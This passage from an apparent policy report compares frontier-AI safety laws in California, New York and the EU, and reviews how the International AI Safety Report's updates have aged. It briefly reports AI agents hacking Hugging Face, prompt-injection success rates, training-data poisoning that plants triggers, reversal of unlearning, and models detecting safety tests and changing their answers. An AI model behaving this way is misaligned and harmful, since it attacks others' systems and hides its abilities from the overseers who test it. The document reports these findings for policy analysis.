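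SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test before release, so a company whose framework calls for few assessments only has to summarize those few.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about.

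California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A large developer can incur a penalty by failing to follow its own framework or by making a materially false statement about its compliance. Under consumer law, a company could protect itself by saying less about its practices, but California requires large developers to disclose theirs.

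The first serious test of SB 53 was the 2026 hack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law did not cover the hack, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) explains that, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators had limited some categories to cases of actual harm. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

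OpenAI is also accused of breaking the existing law. The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, says the company released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is a private group's claim, not an official finding. Outsiders can't yet tell how well incident reporting works, because individual reports are confidential and the state's first annual summaries are due from January 2027.

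### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act began as a tougher bill and ended up similar to California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

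New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a safety framework from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Amendments to the act adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

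New York went further than California in one respect, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In California, the legislature would have to change the law's definitions, on advice from the Department of Technology. New York's office could therefore tighten a vague requirement without a new statute, but nobody can judge its enforcement until the law takes effect.

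Illinois has since enacted a third law built around safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties it covers are binding under the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It states these duties briefly, and the Code sets out one way to fulfil them. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers.

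A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the office a report on each model's risks. It must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

The Code gives the regulator more information than the Seoul text does, but it sets a lower standard for public disclosure, so the public may see less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

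The Act's duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

Independent experts wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025, finishing about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. About 1,000 participants commented, but none had a veto. The delay was much shorter than might be expected with so many participants, which supports the earlier conclusion that how quickly a text is finished depends more on how many parties can block it than on how many take part.

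Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and, like any company that doesn't sign, has to show in some other way that it does.

Mistral's signature is the most interesting, because the company had published no safety framework after signing the Seoul commitments. The legal backing may have led it to sign, though signing doesn't prove that a company is complying.

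The Code shows that drafters can combine speed with legal force if a legislature has already created the duties. Creating those duties as well might have taken more than nine months. Biden's executive order also got its legal force from an existing law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires only some of the voluntary practices. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks and have a system for responding to safety incidents. They report to the science ministry but don't have to publish a framework. Fines are at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing them. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, but its legislators had already been working on AI bills for years, so the act is weak evidence of the summit's influence.

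### What carried over

The table shows what became of the main voluntary promises in the three sets of rules. The last column combines the AI Act with the Code, whose details bind only those who sign it.

| Voluntary promise | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required, and the company must follow it | Required, and the company must follow it | Framework goes to the regulator; the public may get a summary |
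| Set risk thresholds | Company describes its own | Much the same as SB 53 | Company defines which risks are acceptable |
| Test before release | Company summarizes its assessments | Much the same as SB 53 | Required, including simulated attacks |
| Bring in outside testers | Company explains how it uses them | Much the same as SB 53 | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
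| Protect model weights | Company describes its security and must follow it | Much the same as SB 53 | Required |
| Report publicly on models | Required at release | Required at release | Most documents go to the regulator and business customers |
| Label AI content | Not included; a separate California law covers it | Not included | Required by another part of the Act |
| Pay outsiders who find flaws | Not included | Not included | One option for monitoring a model |
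| Research societal risks and work on great challenges | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Required by the Code; the Commission can also order a withdrawal |

Lawmakers mostly carried over promises about documents and procedures. They left out the broad promises to research societal risks and build useful AI, perhaps because no court could decide whether a company had done enough. This fits the view that precise promises pass into law more easily than vague ones, though precision was not sufficient, since the precise promise to reward people who find flaws didn't become a duty either.

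The laws also contain protections that the companies had not promised. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who handle safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. None of the three voluntary texts included this protection.

### The promise to stop

American legislators tried twice to turn this promise into law. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 has neither provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed its own ban on releasing some risky models, which the Carnegie Endowment described that summer. Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

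In California, a developer's voluntary promise to stop can still gain legal force through the developer's own framework. If the framework rules out releasing any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer releases such a model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the law does little to prevent the developer from withdrawing the promise, because the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

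This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, because they face little risk of a penalty if they word their limits loosely. They can also keep stronger promises in a separate document. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and it later dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

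The European Code comes much closer to what the companies promised in Seoul. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to take steps that may include keeping it off the market or withdrawing it. Each company still defines "acceptable" for itself. Under the Act, however, the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whether or not the developer signed the Code. The Seoul text gave no outsider the power to overrule a company. The Commission's power covers only the European market, though, and wouldn't stop a company from training a model elsewhere.

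### Did the promises lead to the laws?

The best evidence for a link between voluntary practices and law is in SB 53 itself. Its legislative findings state that major developers have "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that their reporting is not consistent enough to protect the public. Before the bill passed, Wiener's office wrote in a press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of such commitments into something the public can enforce.

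The findings cite what the companies were already doing, and none mentions the White House, Hiroshima or Seoul texts. Seoul may have helped indirectly, because seven of the original signatories published their first frameworks after the summit, and a practice is easier to call standard when many companies follow it. But legislators could have made the same finding from the three frameworks that existed by the time of the summit.

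The Assembly committee's analysis instead lists the bill's inspirations as SB 1047, the EU AI Act and an expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage the risks and governments check their claims.

California's legislators would almost certainly have tried to regulate frontier models even without the Seoul commitments. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and the legislature passed it that August. The voluntary practice had more influence on what kind of bill could become law. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and banned some releases. Its successor relied on documents that leading companies already published, and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI's opposition shows that some companies still resisted being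 legally required to do what they already did voluntarily.

California was the main influence on New York, which modeled its 2026 amendments on California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. But if each state copies the last, their similar bills are not independent evidence that voluntary promises lead to law.

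EU negotiators agreed on the duties for systemic-risk models in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul text can't have caused them. It could have shaped the Code, which experts wrote while companies were publishing their frameworks, and the Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account. Companies that expected European rules also had another reason to write frameworks.

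Quick voluntary agreements prepared the way for law to a modest extent. Voluntary practice gave legislators a set of duties that companies had already shown they could carry out, though the decision to legislate had other causes.

### Did the promises delay law?

The opposite claim is that voluntary commitments give politicians a reason to delay regulation. Experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz on environmental programmes showed that voluntary action can reduce demand for regulation. Events in Washington on 29 September 2026 at first look like a clear example of this.

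That day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring frontier developers to give a new AI Safety Board access to their models at least 45 days before release. The board, part of the Commerce Department, would have set enforceable technical standards. The bill would also have required developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Later that day, the White House released its accord with six AI companies.

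Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave critics their best evidence. Asked about regulation after the meeting with technology leaders, he promised no legislation and instead praised the industry's voluntary "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review.

The timing makes it hard to blame the accord for the bill's failure. Cruz objected before the White House published the text. Early that morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations on a separate bill had stalled. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation.

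Cruz also gave reasons unrelated to the companies' promises. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges", and argued that a federal standard had to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He said he was working on his own catastrophic risk bill with Republican and Democratic colleagues. He may have had unstated reasons too, but nothing in the public record shows that the accord was one of them.

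The bill's failure that day is also weak evidence of how many senators opposed it, because Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner claimed that nobody he had spoken to in either party thought the Senate should do nothing. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, described a process in which the industry would first work out which rules it could operate under. Supporters of voluntary texts make the same argument, although critics could cite the bill's failure as evidence for their own view.

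Some laws have passed while voluntary pledges on the same subject were in place, which weakens the strong form of the argument that pledges delay legislation. In September 2024, technology companies made voluntary commitments to the White House against image-based sexual abuse. Eight months later, Congress had passed and Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. California and New York also passed their frontier AI laws while the White House and Seoul pledges still stood. We can't tell from these cases whether the laws would have come sooner without the pledges.

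The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that existing voluntary practice limits what lawmakers ask for. Before SB 53 passed, amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The final bill stayed close to what the leading companies were doing. But the committee attributes the changes to opposition from outside the legislature, and Newsom had objected that SB 1047 focused on the largest models and lacked an empirical basis. Industry lobbying and the likelihood of a second veto could have produced the same result even if no company had signed a pledge.

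The legislature has since begun to restore part of what it removed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed laws that month setting up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. These systems would help the state verify whether companies comply, which *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) found it had no systematic way to do.

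### Attempts to override the state laws

The new duties may not last, because Congress can replace state laws with a national one. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on 11 December 2025, which directed agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act later that month. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court to block one.

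Two proposals in 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for overriding state AI laws. One, a bipartisan House draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would override them for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center points out that the draft would also turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into a national framework. If it passed, those states' laws would lose force, but much of their content would continue in federal law.

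Senate negotiators considered a stronger bargain in September. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), their draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Reuters also reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the commerce secretary might gain the power to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would have been the closest American equivalent to a legally enforced promise to stop, but the talks had stalled by the morning of the accord.

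Until Congress acts, the state laws are the main source of binding American rules on frontier safety, and their effects may reach beyond the three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere rather than run a separate system for each state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's experience could also give federal lawmakers evidence about which rules work. Wildeford had hoped that voluntary trials would provide this kind of evidence, but companies could decide how much to reveal about their own trials, while SB 53 requires large developers to disclose some of this information.

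## How the International AI Safety Report was kept up to date

The International AI Safety Report reviews evidence and contains no commitments, so how well it lasts depends on whether its findings stay accurate, whether officials use them and whether governments keep supporting the work.

Reports on AI are hard to make accurate because AI changes while experts are writing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. An out-of-date summary makes the dilemma worse because readers can't tell whether evidence about a risk doesn't exist or arrived after the writers had finished.

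### How the editors make a full edition

A full edition of the report takes about a year. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, and it came out in February 2026. More than 30 people write the report, led by Yoshua Bengio as chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a complete draft to a panel nominated by governments and international organizations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups.

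The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content, so a government can object to a finding but can't remove it. This helps explain how a report backed by some 30 governments can come out every year.

The editors kept the chair, the lead writers and the government panel for the two Key Updates of 2025, but cut the range of subjects, the number of writers and, judging by the acknowledgements, the outside review.

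| | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second Key Update, November 2025 | Full edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Capabilities and selected risks | Safeguards and risk management | All of these |
| Writing team, with the chair | 19 | 14 | More than 30 |
| Outside reviewers named | 5 people | 3 people | 48 organizations and about 70 people |

The difference may be smaller than the last row suggests. *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names four Australian organizations as contributors to the November text, but that text's acknowledgements include none of them. The 2026 edition does acknowledge all four, and the department also lists them on its page about that edition, so it may have used the same list for both.

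### What the updates covered

In the foreword to the October text, Bengio wrote that the new format was needed because AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update*). The chair and lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gave another reason in an opinion piece published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. People get used to new abilities so quickly, they wrote, that they lose track of how fast AI is improving. When the first full edition appeared, "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain implications, and nine months later millions of people used them every day.

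Most of the first Key Update is about what AI models could do. By August 2025, the best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, while models from early 2024 had answered less than 5%. According to the opinion piece, scores on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025.

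The update also reports contrary results. In a simulation of a small software firm, the best AI agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks. Developers at large companies finished 26% more tasks with AI help, but 16 experienced programmers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with it. The update reports little effect on total employment or wages.

*International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers ways of preventing harm. Its main theme is "defence in depth", the use of several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. It uses prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards, to explain why a single safeguard is not enough. Developers' own figures showed the success rate of these attacks falling, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

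A safeguard that stops 93.3% of single attempts has only a 50% chance of stopping ten in a row (0.933^10), assuming the attempts are independent. If a second, equally good safeguard fails independently of the first, only about 0.45% of single attempts get past both, and an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 4% of the time. The real benefit of a second safeguard is smaller, because attackers learn from their failures and a trick that beats one safeguard may beat the next.

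The November text included other discouraging findings. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could give an attacker a way to trigger bad behaviour later. Developers can try to make a downloadable model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others had reversed this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

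### How some of the findings have aged

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, earning a gold-medal score. The first Key Update reported this as a major advance but stressed that such tests are narrower than real research. It also cited a study suggesting that the models might rely on sophisticated pattern-matching. The advance was real, but the caution about research was soon out of date. By July 2026, AI news included the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which the newsletter *AISN #77* covered (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

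**Hacking.** The October text described a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in software and fixed 61%. It added that AI still had serious weaknesses in carrying out a whole attack without human guidance. The February 2026 edition kept this view, stating that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" (quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). The Hugging Face hack happened less than six months later. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated with one another before the hack. One successful attack doesn't prove that AI can do this reliably, but a government that relied on the February finding would have underestimated the danger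 by July.

In October 2025, the evidence that models could recognize a safety test and change their behaviour came from a few studies, mostly in laboratories. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described this behaviour as more common and warned that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The evidence has since grown stronger. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, which collects news from other outlets, carried a report that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

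In all three cases the updates were right about the direction of change, but where they were wrong, they overestimated how long current limits would last.

### How old the evidence was at publication

The January 2025 edition was partly out of date when it appeared. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts had thought out of reach. In a note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) counted himself among those experts and told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

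OpenAI's announcement came at most 26 days after writing on the report ended and at least 29 days before publication, so the editors had time to add a note but not to rework the chapters.

| Text | Evidence runs to | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days |
| First Key Update | August 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 45 to 75 days |
| Second Key Update | July 2025, for attacks on models | 25 November 2025 | 117 to 147 days |
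| Second full edition | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 65 days |

The editors stated the cut-off dates for the two full editions. The first Key Update has no stated cut-off, so its row uses the most recent date attached to a result. The date for the second Key Update is based on the newest models in its chart of prompt injection attacks. Much of its other evidence is probably more recent, so its gap is the least reliable of the four.

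The evidence in the first Key Update was not clearly fresher at publication than the full edition's had been, but readers got the update sooner than the next full edition. On 2 February 2026, the day before that edition came out, someone who had read only the January 2025 report was relying on evidence 424 days old. For someone who had also read the first Key Update, the newest evidence on capabilities was 155 to 185 days old, roughly eight months fresher.

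### What the speed cost

The clearest drawback of the Key Updates was their narrower scope. The first Key Update covers only areas with important new evidence. The second leaves out societal resilience (how well a society withstands harm from AI when other safeguards fail) and refers readers to the 2026 edition for that topic.

The editors narrowed the full report too, so haste can't have been the only reason. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and its main text fell from 229 pages to 156. Bengio and his colleagues said they wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI, where the evidence is thinnest, and to complement a new United Nations panel with a wider remit. Readers who care mainly about discrimination by AI systems still lost a useful source.

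A quick update also has to rely more on the companies it assesses, since independent researchers need time to repeat a test. The first Key Update puts an asterisk on every source that an AI company published, and on every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies, so readers can allow for possible bias. All five sources for its statement about how AI could help someone make a biological weapon have an asterisk. The Key Update acknowledges that the evidence is "limited and contested" and that many studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

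Longer review didn't always produce more careful wording. The October text calls the flaws in the DARPA contest "synthetic", while the summary of the 2026 edition describes them as vulnerabilities "present in real software". The software was real, but the summary doesn't mention that the organizers had planted the flaws.

Comparing the texts can also mislead government officials who see only the headline numbers. In October, the writers reported that AI could complete some programming tasks that take a person over two hours. In February, the figure was about half an hour. The October figure was for tasks that AI completed half the time, and the February one was for tasks it could complete "reliably", so the lower number did not mean that AI had got worse.

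The first and second updates each had a panel from 30 countries, even though governments had less time to read a draft, which could have weakened international support for the report. A government dropped out only for the full edition, which had the longest review.

### Support and use in 2026

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time to inform India's AI Impact Summit later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries nominated a panel member, one fewer than the year before. The United States, whose 2025 nominee came from the Department of Commerce, did not nominate anyone for this edition, while the other 29 countries, including China, stayed. The edition's reference to "over 30 countries and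 international organisations" is accurate only because it counts the UN, the EU and the OECD as well as the 29 countries.

American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, and gave no public reason. The report lost little expertise, because researchers at American universities still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, as they had in 2025. OpenAI, which was not among the named reviewers of the first edition, also reviewed it. The report did lose political support, since the government with the most influence over the leading developers no longer endorsed this shared account of the risks.

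The report also depends heavily on the United Kingdom. The British government commissioned it, and much of the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). Princeton's school of public affairs called the first edition a "U.K. government report" (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*), although the experts had full control of the text. If the British government stopped supporting the report, another sponsor would have to take over the staff work.

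Official use of the report is easiest to see in Australia, where the industry department has web pages briefly summarizing the second Key Update and the 2026 edition. The first summary contains an error. The department wrote that 12 companies published safety frameworks "in 2025", but the update found that at least 12 companies had one by then, including some that had published theirs before 2025.

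A summary on a government website shows that officials read the report, but not that the report changed a decision. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he didn't expect the India summit to produce treaties, but that such events help countries coordinate informally. This informal influence is real but almost impossible to measure.

The Key Updates seem to have stopped, at least for a time. When the Australian department revised its page on 1 June 2026, it still called the November text the "second of 2 key updates". Unless the editors have issued another update since then, the report's newest evidence was 370 days old on 5 December 2026. That is older than the first full edition's evidence was when the editors decided that readers needed an update, and AI had changed a great deal in the meantime.

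A newer body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, now does some of the same work. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and it released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, including human rights, culture and the economy as well as safety. The panel warned that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is similar to the evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report.

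The UN panel reaches governments more directly. Its report informed a meeting in Geneva to which the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But the panel must cover a much wider range of topics, which leaves less room for the detailed work on frontier risks found in the International AI Safety Report. Governments that pay for both may eventually ask whether they need two, and a series is harder to justify when it has gone months without an update.
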